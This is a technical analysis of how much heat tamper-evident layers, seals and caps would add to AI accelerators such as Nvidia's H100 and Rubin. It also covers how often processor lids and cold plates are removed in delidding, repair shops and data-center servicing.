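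The film that adds the fewest degrees is one that the chip's manufacturer deposits on the silicon before assembling the package. A layer that someone else inserts into a finished accelerator, such as a thin sensor chip under the cold plate, also adds a joint that heat must cross. Half a millimeter of silicon with one new joint would add about 13 to 21 °C in total.

### Lower power and older GPUs

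The H100 is easier to seal because it produces less heat per square millimeter. Its compute die is about as large as the A100's, which Ray and colleagues model as 32.4 by 25.5 mm, or 826 mm². If all 700 watts pass through that area, the heat flux is 0.85 W/mm². The same total temperature drop of 50 °C then allows the heat path a resistance of 59 mm²K/W instead of 33.

Plain polyimide still fails by a wide margin, because a single 25-micrometer sheet would add 106 °C to the chip's temperature. Even water at 2 °C, which Ko and colleagues list as the minimum in the industry's liquid-cooling guidelines, would leave only 93 °C between the coolant and the silicon limit.

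One sheet of the best commercial polyimide could work marginally on an H100, but it would raise the chip's temperature by 26 °C. If JetCool is right that 60 °C coolant is sufficient without the sheet, lowering the coolant to about 34 °C might compensate. A second sheet, or a layer of ordinary adhesive, would add too much heat for colder coolant to offset.

Running a newer GPU below its maximum power also allows more thermal resistance. At the 1,800-watt setting that Nvidia offers for Rubin, the heat flux in the example falls to 1.1 W/mm² and the budget rises by 11 mm²K/W to 44 mm²K/W. That increase would be enough for an extra joint, and lowering the power may be the simplest way to accommodate one.

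Later GPUs will need more cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Frore's new LiquidJet coldplates are equipped to handle the spiralling power demands* gives 3,600 watts for Rubin Ultra and 4,400 for its successor, Feynman. How much thermal resistance they can tolerate depends on the area of silicon that carries the heat. If 4,400 watts had to leave through 1,600 mm², the whole path could have a resistance of only 18 mm²K/W, and the microchannel plate described earlier would account for 14 of that.

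The memory beside the compute die produces much less heat. Ray and colleagues assign 5 watts to each HBM stack in their A100 model, over an area of 87 mm². By the same arithmetic, a plain polyimide film over such a stack would make it about 7 °C hotter. A newer stack that used 30 watts over the same area would get 43 °C hotter, so the film would become impractical as stacks use more power. Heat also starts to impair memory at lower temperatures than it does logic. In the same model, the memory must refresh its contents twice as often from 85 °C, cutting its bandwidth by 9 percent, and four times as often from 95 °C, cutting it by 27 percent.

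### Hot spots

Real dies heat unevenly, which the arithmetic so far has ignored. Bizo explains that arithmetic units and control logic give off far more heat per square millimeter than the cache memory around them. HardverFokusz.hu's *Gyémánttal hűti az AI-chipeket a Frore Systems* (2026) describes a planned demonstration of a Frore cold plate on a 2,300-watt Rubin setup with hot spots of 770 W/cm² (7.7 W/mm²), about five times the average in the example.

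That heat also spreads sideways through the silicon before it reaches the top. If it only flowed straight up, the path could have a resistance of at most 6.5 mm²K/W. The cold plate alone would have more than twice that, so Rubin could not run.

How much this helps depends on the size of the hot spot. Heat spreads quickly from small hot spots and slowly from larger ones, John Wilson of Nvidia explained in a talk reported by SemiWiki. A common rule of thumb is that heat spreads outward at 45 degrees as it rises. In a die 0.7 mm thick, a hot spot 0.5 mm wide would then heat an area 1.9 mm wide at the top. The peak heat flux there would be about 1.9 W/mm², only slightly above the average. Heat from a hot spot 5 mm wide would spread much less in proportion to its width, so the flux above it would still be about 5.3 W/mm².

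A micrometer of glass would add 1.4 °C above the small hot spot and about 4 °C above the large one. The best extra joint, at 5 mm²K/W, would add 10 °C and 26 °C. Thin inorganic films therefore remain feasible over hot spots, while an extra joint may add much more heat there than it does on average. The margin is already small. In another demonstration that Wccftech describes, a single-die test chip with a 600 W/cm² hot spot reached 94.1 °C, against a limit of 105 °C.

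Some added layers also raise the chip's temperature less than their resistance suggests, because heat spreads sideways through them. Tom's Hardware's *Diamond-infused watercooling coldplates for 2,300W Nvidia Rubin drop temps* reports that Frore puts a diamond surface on its latest plates to deal with hot spots. The company claims temperatures up to 22 °C lower than with conventional plates, though the redesigned channels also contribute. Diamond conducts heat well enough that it can spread a hot spot over a larger area of the cold plate. Extra silicon does the same to a lesser degree, so half a millimeter of it above a small hot spot may add less than 5 °C. A film of glass or polyimide is too thin and conducts too poorly to spread heat noticeably.

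A lid also spreads heat, so a layer that conducts poorly is slightly better placed above the lid than below it. If the lid doubled the area carrying the heat, each temperature drop in the table would halve for a layer on top of it, but the drop across plain polyimide would still be 94 °C.

An accelerator's power draw also changes from moment to moment. *Cross-Layer Analysis* checked its thermal model against an H100 by reading the die's temperature sensor every 20 milliseconds while the load jumped between 131 and 692 watts. In the model of a stacked accelerator, adding 3 or 10 mm of copper to the cold plate reduced the temperature swings by only 17 to 45 percent, because the fastest changes happen inside the die. The added copper also raised the lowest operating temperature by up to 7.7 °C. A thick metal plate over the dies would therefore be a poor way to steady their temperature, however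 well it protected them from tampering.

These corrections can change a figure by a factor of two or three. Ordinary polyimide would still be unworkable on a 2,400-watt GPU, but the difference could determine whether an extra joint or a hypothetical 3 W/mK film is practical. A manufacturer would need a full simulation with the chip's actual power map before choosing either.

### What a degree is worth

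A GPU that stays under its temperature limit can still lose performance by running hotter. Transistors leak current even when they aren't switching. Tom's Hardware reports Frore's estimate that this leakage roughly doubles for every 10 °C increase, while the power needed for switching rises by about 2 percent. GPUs usually reach their power limit before their temperature limit, so power lost to leakage is no longer available for computing.

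Frore Systems estimates that making a GPU 10 °C cooler yields about 15 percent more tokens per watt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and data centers often sell their output by the token. According to Tom's Hardware, Frore calculates that removing Rubin's lid would cool the silicon by up to 20 °C and raise tokens per watt by up to 35 percent. A bare package with a phase-change TIM would be up to 14 °C cooler than even a lidded one with liquid metal. Frore's *Burning Cash* (2026) credits the company's own cold plate with a reduction of 6 to 12 °C and a gain of 10 to 25 percent in tokens per watt.

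Frore calculated all of these figures rather than measuring them, and it sells the cooling product that the white paper recommends. It combined published or assumed values for Rubin with its own estimates of how cold plates perform.

The 20 °C for the lid is at least physically plausible. In the example, it corresponds to a resistance of 13 mm²K/W. A copper lid 3 mm thick, like the heat spreader in Ray and colleagues' model, has a resistance of 7.5 mm²K/W, and the second interface adds 5 to 10, for a total of 12.5 to 17.5. Bizo estimates that removing the lid generally lets an operator use coolant only 5 to 10 °C warmer, though that range isn't specific to Rubin.

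The 15 percent gain in tokens per watt is harder to accept without data. For leakage and switching alone to produce it, leakage would have to account for nearly a quarter of the GPU's power at the higher temperature. If leakage accounted for a tenth, the gain would be about 7 percent. Frore's gain for 20 °C is also more than twice its gain for 10 °C, although the second 10 °C should help less because there is less leakage left to remove. Cooler chips can run at lower voltage, which may explain part of this.

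Ray and colleagues' model gives a smaller effect than Frore's. Improving the TIM from 5 to 50 W/mK, which would cool an A100's die by about 8 °C, raised performance by up to 6.8 percent. That was for designs with stacked memory and compute dies, and the side-by-side arrangement of current accelerators already lost little speed to heat. However, Ray and colleagues estimate how fast the work gets done, while Frore estimates how much gets done per watt. Both models are compatible with Nvidia's statement, through Parker, that its processors keep their full performance on 45 °C coolant.

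If Frore is right, a micrometer of glass would reduce a GPU's tokens per watt by about 1.5 percent, and an extra joint would reduce them by 10 to 19 percent. An operator that spends $50,000 on an accelerator and its share of the building, and whose output is limited by available power, would lose roughly $5,000 to $9,500 of that spending to the joint. If the sensitivity were half of Frore's figure, the operator would still lose more than $2,500.

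The operator could instead keep the silicon at its old temperature by using colder coolant. Coolant that now enters at 45 °C would have to enter at 44 °C to make up for the glass film, or at 30 to 37 °C to make up for an extra joint. In a cool climate, outdoor radiators can supply even the colder range for most of the year. Ko and colleagues found that radiators in Tampa, Florida, could not hold even 32 °C in summer, so a data center there might need chillers. On six summer days in their simulation, a plant that chilled its water to 12 °C used 260 to 386 kilowatts to cool computers drawing up to 2,143 kilowatts, while a plant that supplied 45 °C water used 9 to 17 kilowatts. Making up for a joint would take much less chilling than cooling the water to 12 °C.

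## What laboratory tests of bare-die cooling show

In *Characterization of Thermally-Enhanced Advanced Electronic Flip Chip CSP Packages*, Aslani Amoli, Sridhar and colleagues at Texas Instruments compared how well three packages cooled the same test die, which was 8 mm on a side. One package had a copper lid, one left the back of the die exposed, and one covered the die completely in plastic (overmolding). Compared with the overmolded die, in still air at 85 °C, the exposed die could use 12 percent more power before it reached 105 °C, and the lidded die could use 22 percent more.

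The lidded package cooled best because none of the packages had a heat sink. Most of the heat went down through the solder into the circuit board, and the lid helped the rest escape into the air. The ranking therefore doesn't apply to a package under a cold plate. The test does show why enclosing a low-power chip in plastic hardly affects its cooling, since the heat leaves through the bottom, but an AI accelerator has no comparable path for its heat.

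An exposed die cools better than a lidded one when the heat sink spreads heat well, as Electronics Cooling found with 18 mm dies. A poor heat sink can mask the effect of a layer above the die. In the same tests, the lidded package had the lower resistance between the silicon and the heat sink when the heat sink was thin aluminum. But that resistance was only about a twenty-fifth of the total between the silicon and the air, so the chip's final temperature hardly changed. A good cold plate removes most of the other resistance, so each layer above the die makes up a larger share of the total.

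The closest test to a real AI accelerator comes from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's GPUs. It built a dummy package with four compute dies and eight HBM stacks, using heaters in place of working circuits. With 1 to 2 liters of 40 °C water a minute, a cold plate removed 1.9 to 2.3 kilowatts from the lidded version and 2.5 to 3.0 kilowatts, about 30 percent more, from the lidless version (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026, *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*).

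The heaters covered about 1,400 mm², roughly half of the interposer. If TSMC let the silicon run 60 °C hotter than the incoming water, the whole path from silicon to water had an area thermal resistance of 37 to 44 mm²K/W with the lid and 28 to 34 mm²K/W without it. The lid and its second layer of thermal interface material would account for 9 to 11 mm²K/W of that. An extra joint under the cold plate would add 5 to 10 mm²K/W, so adding a separate tamper sheet to a lidless package could cancel most of the benefit of removing the lid.

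Pumping coolant faster wouldn't make up for such a sheet. In both versions, raising the flow above 4 liters a minute improved cooling only slightly, because the thermal interface material (TIM) had become the bottleneck.

Ordinary interfaces can have much higher thermal resistance than TSMC's. In *Efficient Chip-cooling using Embedded Biomimetic Microfluidics*, van Erp, Fahrni and colleagues (2025) attribute 0.17 °C per watt to the lid and two TIM layers of an Intel i9 desktop processor. Over its 181 mm² die, that is 31 mm²K/W, nearly the entire heat budget of the 2,400-watt GPU in the earlier example.

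### Clamping a cooler onto the die

The most detailed public rules for mounting a cooler on bare silicon come from AMD and from Xilinx, a chip designer that AMD bought in 2022. Most packages in AMD's Versal line of reconfigurable chips are lidless with a stiffener ring, according to AMD's *Flip-Chip Packages* (2026). These packages are smaller than those of the largest AI accelerators, but the cooler has to make contact with the silicon in the same way.

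AMD's *Thermal Solution Considerations* (2025) recommends a pressure of 20 to 50 pounds per square inch (psi) and a mounting with four screw holes. The pressure squeezes the TIM to its minimum thickness, and the four screws keep the pressure even. *Designing Heatsinks and Thermal Solutions for Xilinx Devices* (Xilinx, 2022) recommends springs on the screws to keep the force within range as parts expand. Pressure outside the range can worsen the cooling or damage the corners and edges of the device. A tilted cooler can damage a bare die by pressing too hard on a small part of it, whereas a lid might only deform.

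An example from Xilinx shows how much room a seal would have. The package measures 47.5 by 45 mm, with a stiffener ring 6 mm wide around the edge. The dies together take up 29.16 by 29.23 mm in the middle. The cooler's pedestal, like the one on Google's cold plate for TPUv4, must cover all the dies without touching the ring, so it can be at most 35.5 by 33 mm.

The smallest pedestal the rules allow leaves a gap of 3.2 mm on two sides and 1.9 mm on the other two. A narrow seal could fit there, but it would have to go around or over the capacitors beside the dies without pressing on them.

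The top of the stiffener ring looks like a better place. It offers a flat strip 6 mm wide that carries no heat and has no capacitors. However, Xilinx doesn't want the cooler to touch the ring, and a gasket between them would take up some of the force intended for the dies. At 20 to 50 psi, the dies in the example need a total force of about 118 to 294 newtons, roughly the weight of 12 to 30 kilograms. A rubber gasket 2 mm wide around the middle of the ring, compressed at 15 psi, would need another 33 newtons. Stronger springs could supply that, but if the gasket hardened with age, the pressure on the dies would change, and their temperature might too.

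Above the dies, an uneven tamper layer is a bigger mechanical problem than a thick one, because a manufacturer could shorten the pedestal to make room for the thickness. Xilinx wants the cooler's contact surface to be flat to within 50 micrometers, and a layer with steps or wrinkles would use up that tolerance. If the TIM conducts 5 W/mK, a gap 50 micrometers too wide adds 10 mm²K/W of thermal resistance, or 15 °C at the heat flux of the 2,400-watt GPU. A rigid sensor chip that covered only half of the dies would also double the pressure on that half and leave a gap over the rest.

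Glue can make a tamper-evident seal because it tears when someone lifts the cooler. But Xilinx advises against gluing the cooler to its chips because adhesives make uneven contact, can fail under shock and complicate repairs. With a bead of glue at the edge of the cold plate, uneven contact wouldn't matter because no heat has to pass through the glue, but the bead could still fail under shock and would still complicate repairs.

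With a good TIM, an extra joint can add somewhat less thermal resistance than the earlier estimate. For one phase-change material on a cooler with a finely grooved surface, Xilinx tells engineers to model a layer 70 micrometers thick that conducts 20 W/mK. That layer has a resistance of 3.5 mm²K/W, which adds about 5 °C in the 2,400-watt example. The figure includes the benefit of the grooves, so a joint between two smooth surfaces would probably have a higher resistance.

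Xilinx also describes a floating lid, a separate heat spreader with its own pedestal and with pins on its underside that fit into holes in the stiffener ring. Engineers use it mainly on prototypes, because a one-piece cooler removes heat and withstands drops and vibration better. But a manufacturer could seal such a lid permanently to the ring, and technicians could then remove the cold plate above it without breaking the seal. The package would again need two layers of TIM, so it would lose much of the advantage of having no lid.

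An ordinary lid would need changes before it could serve as a sealed cover. Xilinx's lidded packages have vent holes that let out gas and moisture. To block probes, a manufacturer would have to cover or redirect those holes without trapping moisture.

### Bending, ageing and cracking

Clamping a cooler onto a bare die doesn't usually break the die, at least in a modest package. In *Mechanical and board level reliability considerations of lidless flip chip BGA packaging*, Low, Singh and colleagues (2013) tried three ways of attaching a heat sink to a bare die: curing it in place, screwing it down with springs and fastening it with push pins. They also varied the thermal interface material and the mounting force. None of the methods damaged the die or its solder joints, and the package held up about as well as a standard one under temperature changes, shock and vibration.

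Larger packages bend more, which is one reason manufacturers in 2012 mostly used exposed dies in low-power products and at sizes below 8 mm, according to Electronics Cooling. Semiconductor Engineering's *Novel Assembly Approaches For 3D Device Stacks* reports that TSMC's dummy accelerator, which is far bigger, warped by 160 to 190 micrometers. That is more than twice the thickness of the TIM layer that Xilinx recommends modeling. A clamped cooler flattens some of the bend, but the clamping force presses on the silicon and solder.

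Chip Scale Review (2021) describes a study of 26 circuit-board assemblies whose packages held several dies side by side under heat sinks pressed on at 30 psi. Combining a heat sink with a stiff plate behind the board significantly shortened the life of the solder joints. According to Chip Scale Review, the assembly could no longer bend freely, so more of the strain from uneven expansion went into the solder, and a joint at the corner failed first. A computer model of the lidless package predicted the lifetimes to within 10 percent.

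A rigid seal around the cold plate could have the same effect if it locked the plate, the stiffener ring and the board together, because they could not move relative to one another as they heated up. A flexible seal would put less stress on the solder but would be easier for an intruder to push aside, so the sensing part would need to detect small movements without reacting to the normal ones.

Cracks can also start inside the package. Ian Hsu of the chip designer MediaTek studied a package 85 mm on a side with two silicon interposers, and lists warpage, cracks in the epoxy under the dies and peeling of the plastic around them among the main difficulties. In *Module Stress Reduction for 2.5D TSV Based Heterogeneous Package*, engineers cycled a package with dummy compute and memory dies between −65 and 125 °C, then cut it open and found cracks in the epoxy. Those temperatures are much harsher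 than those in a data center, so the test reveals a weak point but not how soon it would fail in service.

Much less public data exists on how often the silicon itself cracks under a cold plate. Rubin's bridges are reportedly fragile without a lid. The successful heat-sink tests of 2013 provide little evidence about them, because uneven pressure can damage a package with two large dies and bridges between them in more places. A designer who adds a stiff layer above such a package would have to repeat the tests on that exact assembly.

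Bending also wears out the thermal interface material, through a process called pump-out. As a chip heats and cools, the gap between the die and the cooler narrows in some places and widens in others. The narrowing squeezes paste toward the edges, and some of it doesn't return when the gap widens again. Air pockets form in its place, and the chip runs hotter.

Measured rates of pump-out for large accelerators under cold plates are hard to find. Xilinx recommends etching shallow grooves into the cooler's contact surface, partly to hold spare TIM and release it as the surfaces flex. It saw improvements of 1 to 5 °C with the grooves, but they also help in other ways, such as giving trapped bubbles somewhere to go. For its own accelerator cards, the company chose a phase-change material that resists drying out.

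The same movement could wear out a tamper layer. A thin film deposited on the silicon bends with it, but a loose sheet may rub against the die or the cold plate. A tamper-responsive seal will raise a false alarm if its wires break after a few thousand heating cycles. Worn TIM is also one reason to remove the cold plate, which would also remove any seal around the plate's edge.

### Coolant inside the silicon

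The thermal interface material (TIM) limits how well any cold plate can cool a chip, so several companies are trying to eliminate it by putting coolant in direct contact with the silicon. Microsoft and the Swiss startup Corintis have cut channels into the backs of working processors, where there is room for them as long as they stop short of the transistors.

van Erp and colleagues worked on two Intel desktop processors. In one, an i7 with a die 420 micrometers thick, they etched channels 230 micrometers deep. The i9 had a thicker die of 870 micrometers, and its channels were 500 micrometers deep. They used software to arrange the channels so that narrow ones lay over the hot spots, with wider ones feeding them, rather like blood vessels.

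The team attached a small water injection head to the die with double-sided adhesive and epoxy. A manifold with three O-rings sat on top, and the assembly passed a leak test at 5 bar. The i7 had to slow down at 160 watts with air cooling and at 250 watts with a cold plate. With channels in the silicon, it reached 350 watts without overheating, and the team stopped only because the chip had reached its maximum safe voltage. On the i9, the thermal resistance from the processor's cores to the incoming water was 0.16 °C per watt. The lid and TIM layers alone had accounted for 0.17, so even a perfect cold plate on top of them could not have matched it.

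Microsoft announced its own results in September 2025. Bolgar's *AI chips are getting hotter* reports that, in laboratory tests, the channels removed heat up to three times better than cold plates and cut the maximum temperature rise inside a GPU by 65 percent, depending on the chip and its workload. Microsoft's *Microfluidic cooling* (2025) adds that the technique can handle more than 1 kW/cm² (10 W/mm²), nearly seven times the average heat flux in the 2,400-watt example.

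The company has since tested an Nvidia GH200, a module that combines a Hopper GPU with a CPU. Ahmad and colleagues report that straight channels etched into the GPU lowered its thermal resistance by 51 to 60 percent at a flow rate of one liter a minute. The thermal resistance of the memory stacks fell by only 27 to 37 percent, because they still had a cold plate and thermal interface material. Over six months, Microsoft recorded nine possible clogging events in about 4,370 observations and found no measurable erosion of the silicon. The module also completed three weeks of repeated benchmarks and another week of continuous running. Microsoft is still testing how often whole clusters would fail.

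TSMC leaves tiny silicon pillars on the back of the die and lets water flow between them. In 2025 its cooler removed just over 3 kilowatts with 10 liters a minute, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The version that Ahmad and colleagues describe removed 4 kilowatts at 4 liters a minute and 5.3 kilowatts at 8. The higher flow rate works out to 1.5 liters a minute per kilowatt, the top of the range that parts of the industry have agreed on for cold plates. But at 2 liters a minute, the pillars did no better than a cold plate on bare dies.

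The advantage was smaller in TSMC's earlier work. TSMC's *Off-chip Interconnect* lists a 2021 experiment in which direct liquid cooling had a thermal resistance of 0.055 °C per watt, compared with 0.064 with a lid and TIM. Nenni (2025) repeats those figures in *Breaking the Thermal Wall*, alongside a claim that the system could run at more than 2.6 kilowatts with a temperature rise below 63 °C. At 0.055 °C per watt, 2.6 kilowatts would cause a rise of 143 °C, so the numbers can't all describe the same test.

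These experiments are also a warning to seal designers about what a well-equipped laboratory can do to a finished chip. Van Erp and colleagues took processors that Intel had already packaged and removed more than half the thickness of the silicon in places, and the processors kept working. The i9 had a metal coating on its back that blocked chemical etching, so they cut through the coating with a laser. Neither bare silicon nor a plain layer of metal would stop a determined intruder, so a protective layer needs to detect the cutting or make it obvious afterwards.

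### Whether the channel cap could be the barrier

Coolant channels in the die remove the flat, solid surface on which a tamper layer would rest. In TSMC's design, only the tips of the pillars remain, and the water has to flow freely between them. A manufacturer could perhaps coat the channel walls with a micrometer of glass, which would add little thermal resistance. But it would be difficult to print fine sensing wires at the bottom of a trench hundreds of micrometers deep.

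However, the channels need a cap to keep the water in, and hardly any heat has to pass through it because the coolant picks up the heat underneath and carries it away sideways. A manufacturer could therefore cover the cap with several layers of ordinary polyimide mesh, which would block too much heat if placed between a die and a cold plate. For the compute dies, this would remove the main thermal obstacle to a tamper layer.

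Another design leaves the die whole and bonds a separate silicon cooler onto it. In 2021, TSMC compared channels in the die with channels in a second piece of silicon, attached with either silicon oxide or liquid metal. The channels in the die performed best by far, removing up to 2.6 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Exploring On-Chip, Semiconductor-Integrated Watercooling*. 3D InCites' *Meeting the Thermal Challenge of High-Performance Compute ICs* describes a silicon cold plate, developed by the chip-technology company Adeia, that bonds directly to the chip without TIM.

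With a bonded cooler, the heat has to cross the joint, so a thick mesh can't go there, but fine wires within a thin layer of oxide might fit. An intruder would then have to break the bond or drill through the cooler to reach the die. The sensing circuit would also need electrical connections, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that researchers at Georgia Tech have made silicon heat sinks with vertical wiring through them. No one appears to have tested a tamper sensor in such a joint, but the manufacturing steps it would need are at least related to existing ones.

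How well a cap resists removal depends on how the manufacturer attaches it. Nenni describes TSMC's silicon cooler as fusion-bonded to the back of the chip, which forms a hermetic seal without glue. Separating the two without breaking the silicon would probably be hard. TSMC's pillar design instead uses a rubbery sealant around the compute dies, which has to stretch as the package bends. The sealant passed a helium leak test and a moisture test, but someone could presumably cut through it with a blade and apply new sealant. The Belgian research center imec built fully closed channels to avoid depending on such a joint. Its *How to efficiently cool power electronics and optoelectronic sensors* explains that sealing open channels depends entirely on the bond between the two pieces of silicon.

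A leak-tight cap may not be the original. Van Erp and colleagues made their injection head watertight with adhesive, epoxy and O-rings, and an intruder could attach a replacement for a damaged cap in a similar way. An inspector would therefore need something harder to fake than a pressure test result, such as a sensor connected to a key inside the die.

The coolant openings are another weak point. Water must enter and leave through the cap, so the cap can't be a continuous barrier. The channels are about as wide as a human hair, too narrow for most tools, but an intruder could pump in a chemical that dissolves silicon, and a mesh on top of the cap wouldn't detect it.

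The cap also protects only the dies beneath it. In Microsoft's GH200 the memory stacks stayed under a conventional cold plate, and TSMC formed its pillars only on the compute dies, so the memory would need its own seal. Repairs would also be harder. Technicians can replace a clogged cold plate, but if the clogged channels are part of the die and the cap is permanently sealed, they may have to discard the whole package.

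## How routinely lids and cold plates are removed

People routinely remove lids and coolers from working hardware. PC enthusiasts take the lids off their processors to cool them better, which suggests that an ordinary lid would give an intruder little trouble. Data-center technicians open servers to replace failed parts, and some of those repairs would break a seal around a cold plate.

### Delidding a consumer processor

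Enthusiasts remove processor lids, which they call delidding, to put a cooler directly on the silicon, as Overclock3D's *Delidded Ryzen 9 9950X3D runs 23 degrees cooler than stock* explains. Some then use the lower temperature to run the processor faster.

Roman Hartung, an overclocker known as der8auer, made several of the best-known measurements. After he removed the lid from AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X3D, a 16-core desktop processor, it ran about 23 °C cooler at its normal settings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Delidded AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D runs 23 degrees cooler*. With a higher power limit, it was 9 percent faster in one benchmark, but Overclock3D notes that it drew 73 percent more power.

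Hartung had earlier delidded the Ryzen 9 7900X, which has a thick lid and which AMD allows to run at up to 95 °C. HotHardware's *Delidded Ryzen 9 7900X Shows A Huge Drop In Temps* reports that it then ran about 20 °C cooler. Tom's Hardware's *Ryzen 9 7900X Delidded* adds that he could then run all 12 cores at 5.50 GHz by raising the voltage only 30 millivolts.

These drops are close to the 20 °C that Frore calculated for Rubin, but the similarity may be partly coincidence, because the lids, interface materials and coolers all differ.

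How hard a lid is to remove depends on what is between it and the die. Adhesive usually holds the lid's rim to the substrate. If the gap over the die contains only thermal paste, the lid comes off once the adhesive gives way. In a soldered processor, solder also bonds the lid to the die, so any pull on the lid is transferred to the die.

Soldered lids can also be removed. Club386's *Delidded AMD Ryzen 7 5800X3D 3D V-Cache chip runs 10°C cooler* describes an owner who removed one and replaced the solder with liquid metal, which lowered the chip's temperature by about 10 °C. This processor is difficult to delid because it has many small capacitors around its dies and less silicon than usual above the transistors, so one slip can ruin it.

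Removing a lid doesn't require a laboratory. Thermal Grizzly, which makes cooling products, sells a delidding tool called the Delid-Die-Mate, and Hartung used a tool of that name on the 7900X. TweakTown's *Thermal Grizzly now selling delidded Ryzen 9 9800X3D CPUs* quotes a statement in which the company calls delidding "a well-known practice among PC enthusiasts" and warns that it voids the manufacturer's warranty.

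Nobody seems to publish how often delidding destroys a processor. *Delid and direct die for Ryzen 9 9900X with Thermal Grizzly*, a review by a team that delidded its own chip, warns only that there is always some risk.

Buyers can also avoid that risk by buying processors that Thermal Grizzly has already delidded. KitGuru's *Thermal Grizzly now offers delidded Ryzen 9 9950X3D2 CPUs, backed by warranty* lists six models from AMD and Intel. According to TechPowerUp, the company tests each processor after removing the lid and gives the buyer a record of the test and a microscope photograph of the chip.

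Tom's Hardware's *Thermal Grizzly's delidded Ryzen 7 9850X3D is twice the price* lists four of the six models at $794 to $1,169, each with a 24-month warranty. The markup is weak evidence of how often chips break, because a company that charges double could destroy almost half the chips it buys and still recover what it paid for them. However, a company losing that many chips would be unlikely to sell six models.

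### Putting the lid back

Whether the lid can be refitted matters as much for tampering as whether it can be removed, and the evidence is mixed. In *RTX 5090 FE Liquid Metal Swap*, a TechPowerUp forum thread, one user writes that many delidders reuse the original lid. Thermal Grizzly, however, voids its own warranty on the delidded 9950X3D2 if the buyer refits the lid. Vortez's *Thermal Grizzly Pre-Delidded AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D2 CPU Now Available* explains that the dies and the lid no longer meet closely enough for liquid metal or another thermal interface material to fill the gap properly.

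An intruder may not need the original lid. Thermal Grizzly also sells a replacement heat spreader designed for delidded processors, so a small company can make a lid of the right height.

An inspector couldn't rely on temperature to spot a refitted lid. A badly fitted lid would make the chip run hot, but the 5800X3D ran cooler after its owner replaced the solder with liquid metal. Fresh adhesive around the rim or missing solder underneath would be better signs, though the inspector would have to remove the lid to see the solder. The manufacturers never meant these lids as tamper seals, so the glue has no unique pattern or serial number that an intruder would need to copy.

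An accelerator package would be harder to open without damage. The die of a Ryzen 7 9800X3D is 70.6 mm², according to the same forum discussion, while the example Rubin GPU has about 1,600 mm² of compute silicon. The GPU also has memory stacks beside that silicon and fragile bridges between its two dies. A mistake would cost tens of thousands of dollars instead of several hundred.

However, if Rubin has a graphene pad under its lid, as Tom's Hardware describes, the lid may not be soldered to the silicon. It could then be easier to lift than a soldered lid of the same size.

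The fragility is a bigger obstacle to an intruder who wants to modify 5,000 GPUs and keep them running than to one who needs to extract a single identity key. The second intruder can destroy nine GPUs and still succeed with the tenth.

Gaming graphics cards are a closer match for a lidless accelerator, because the cooler normally sits on the bare GPU die. The forum users put the die in Nvidia's RTX 5090 at 750 mm², nearly as large as an H100's. They treat removing the cooler and replacing the interface material as ordinary upkeep. One reports a card that reached 110 °C after six or seven months on its factory paste, while another had used the same paste for years without trouble. These anecdotes can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that people with no special training regularly expose large bare dies and get the cards working again.

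### Repair shops and cloud companies

Businesses outside Nvidia's control already repair data-center GPUs. US export rules bar Nvidia from selling or servicing its H100 in China, so owners of smuggled units there need someone else to repair them. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, describes about a dozen small firms that fix H100s, A100s and other chips.

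One of these firms repairs up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and has a test room with space for 256 servers. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. Another repairs up to 200 a month and charges about 10 percent of the GPU's original price. At full capacity, those two firms alone would repair 8,400 GPUs a year.

The firms diagnose and repair faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, among other things. The article doesn't mention lids, and it is unclear how extensive the memory repairs are. An H100's memory stacks are inside the package, so replacing one would be far more delicate than replacing the whole package. Still, repairing the board under a GPU often involves removing the cooler, and these firms evidently do that kind of work cheaply and in volume.

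A seal that disabled the GPU when someone opened it would end this trade. Supporters of export controls might welcome that, since the smuggled chips are the ones lawmakers want to track. But legitimate owners would also lose independent repair, which may be their cheapest option once the warranty expires. In other countries, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under warranty, but the warranty normally lasts three years.

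The report that cloud companies are considering delidded Rubin GPUs is weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware attributes it to Frore Systems, which sells cold plates, and names none of the companies. Frore's July 29, 2026 press release announcing its white paper doesn't mention delidding. However, the DIGITIMES report that Nvidia was making Rubin's lid detachable lends it some support.

Operators have a real incentive to remove lids if Frore's modeled gains are even roughly right. If removing the lid raised a GPU's output by 10 percent, an operator could break one GPU in 11 and still get the same total output from the rest. This calculation leaves out labor, delays and any loss of warranty, but it suggests that a modest breakage rate wouldn't stop a company that was short of electricity.

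If large operators started delidding, a missing lid would no longer be suspicious. The companies doing the work would also develop tools and methods for opening these packages safely, which other people could learn.

### Who services an accelerator

In an ordinary data center, the technicians who open accelerators follow instructions that increasingly come from software. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Google uses for its GPUs and TPUs. When monitoring finds a problem, the system takes the machine offline and runs hours of tests. HardwareDx, a machine-learning model, then identifies the component most likely to be faulty, and a technician carries out the recommended repair. The machine is tested again, and the cycle repeats until it passes or an expert takes over.

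Each machine has more than 100 parts that a technician can replace. For a suspected processor fault, the plan is to reseat the processor (remove and reconnect it), then replace it if that fails, and then replace the motherboard. Wen and colleagues note that a single reseat may resolve many failures, so a technician may remove a healthy component and put it straight back.

Technicians also sometimes work on the wrong part. When several GPUs in a machine seemed to be missing, HardwareDx recommended repairing the data connections they shared in 76.3 percent of the cases that Wen and colleagues analyzed. It recommended repairing the GPUs, the obvious parts to suspect, in only 8.5 percent and the circuit board behind them in 6.8 percent. Google's older rules handled such cases less well. Better diagnosis would reduce the number of seals that technicians break unnecessarily, and HardwareDx has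 already cut the average repair time on H100 machines by 18.3 percent.

According to Google Cloud's *Report and repair faulty TPU hosts in All Capacity mode*, a customer who reports a faulty TPU machine can choose to have the repair process begin immediately. This is convenient for an honest customer, but it also lets someone outside the company prompt a legitimate service visit.

After a repair or a hardware swap, Google puts GPU systems through the same qualification tests as new ones, including thermal and mechanical stress tests, according to Google Cloud's *Proactive prevention*. An operator with a similar process could check and record seals at that point without scheduling a separate inspection.

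### What comes off with the hoses

Much of the maintenance on a liquid cooling system does not involve the chip package. Quick disconnects are hose couplings that close automatically when pulled apart, so a technician can remove a part without draining the loop. Padilla and Iyengar describe six pump modules, including one spare, in the cabinets that pump coolant to Google's racks. Quick disconnects let a technician isolate any module for service while the others keep running.

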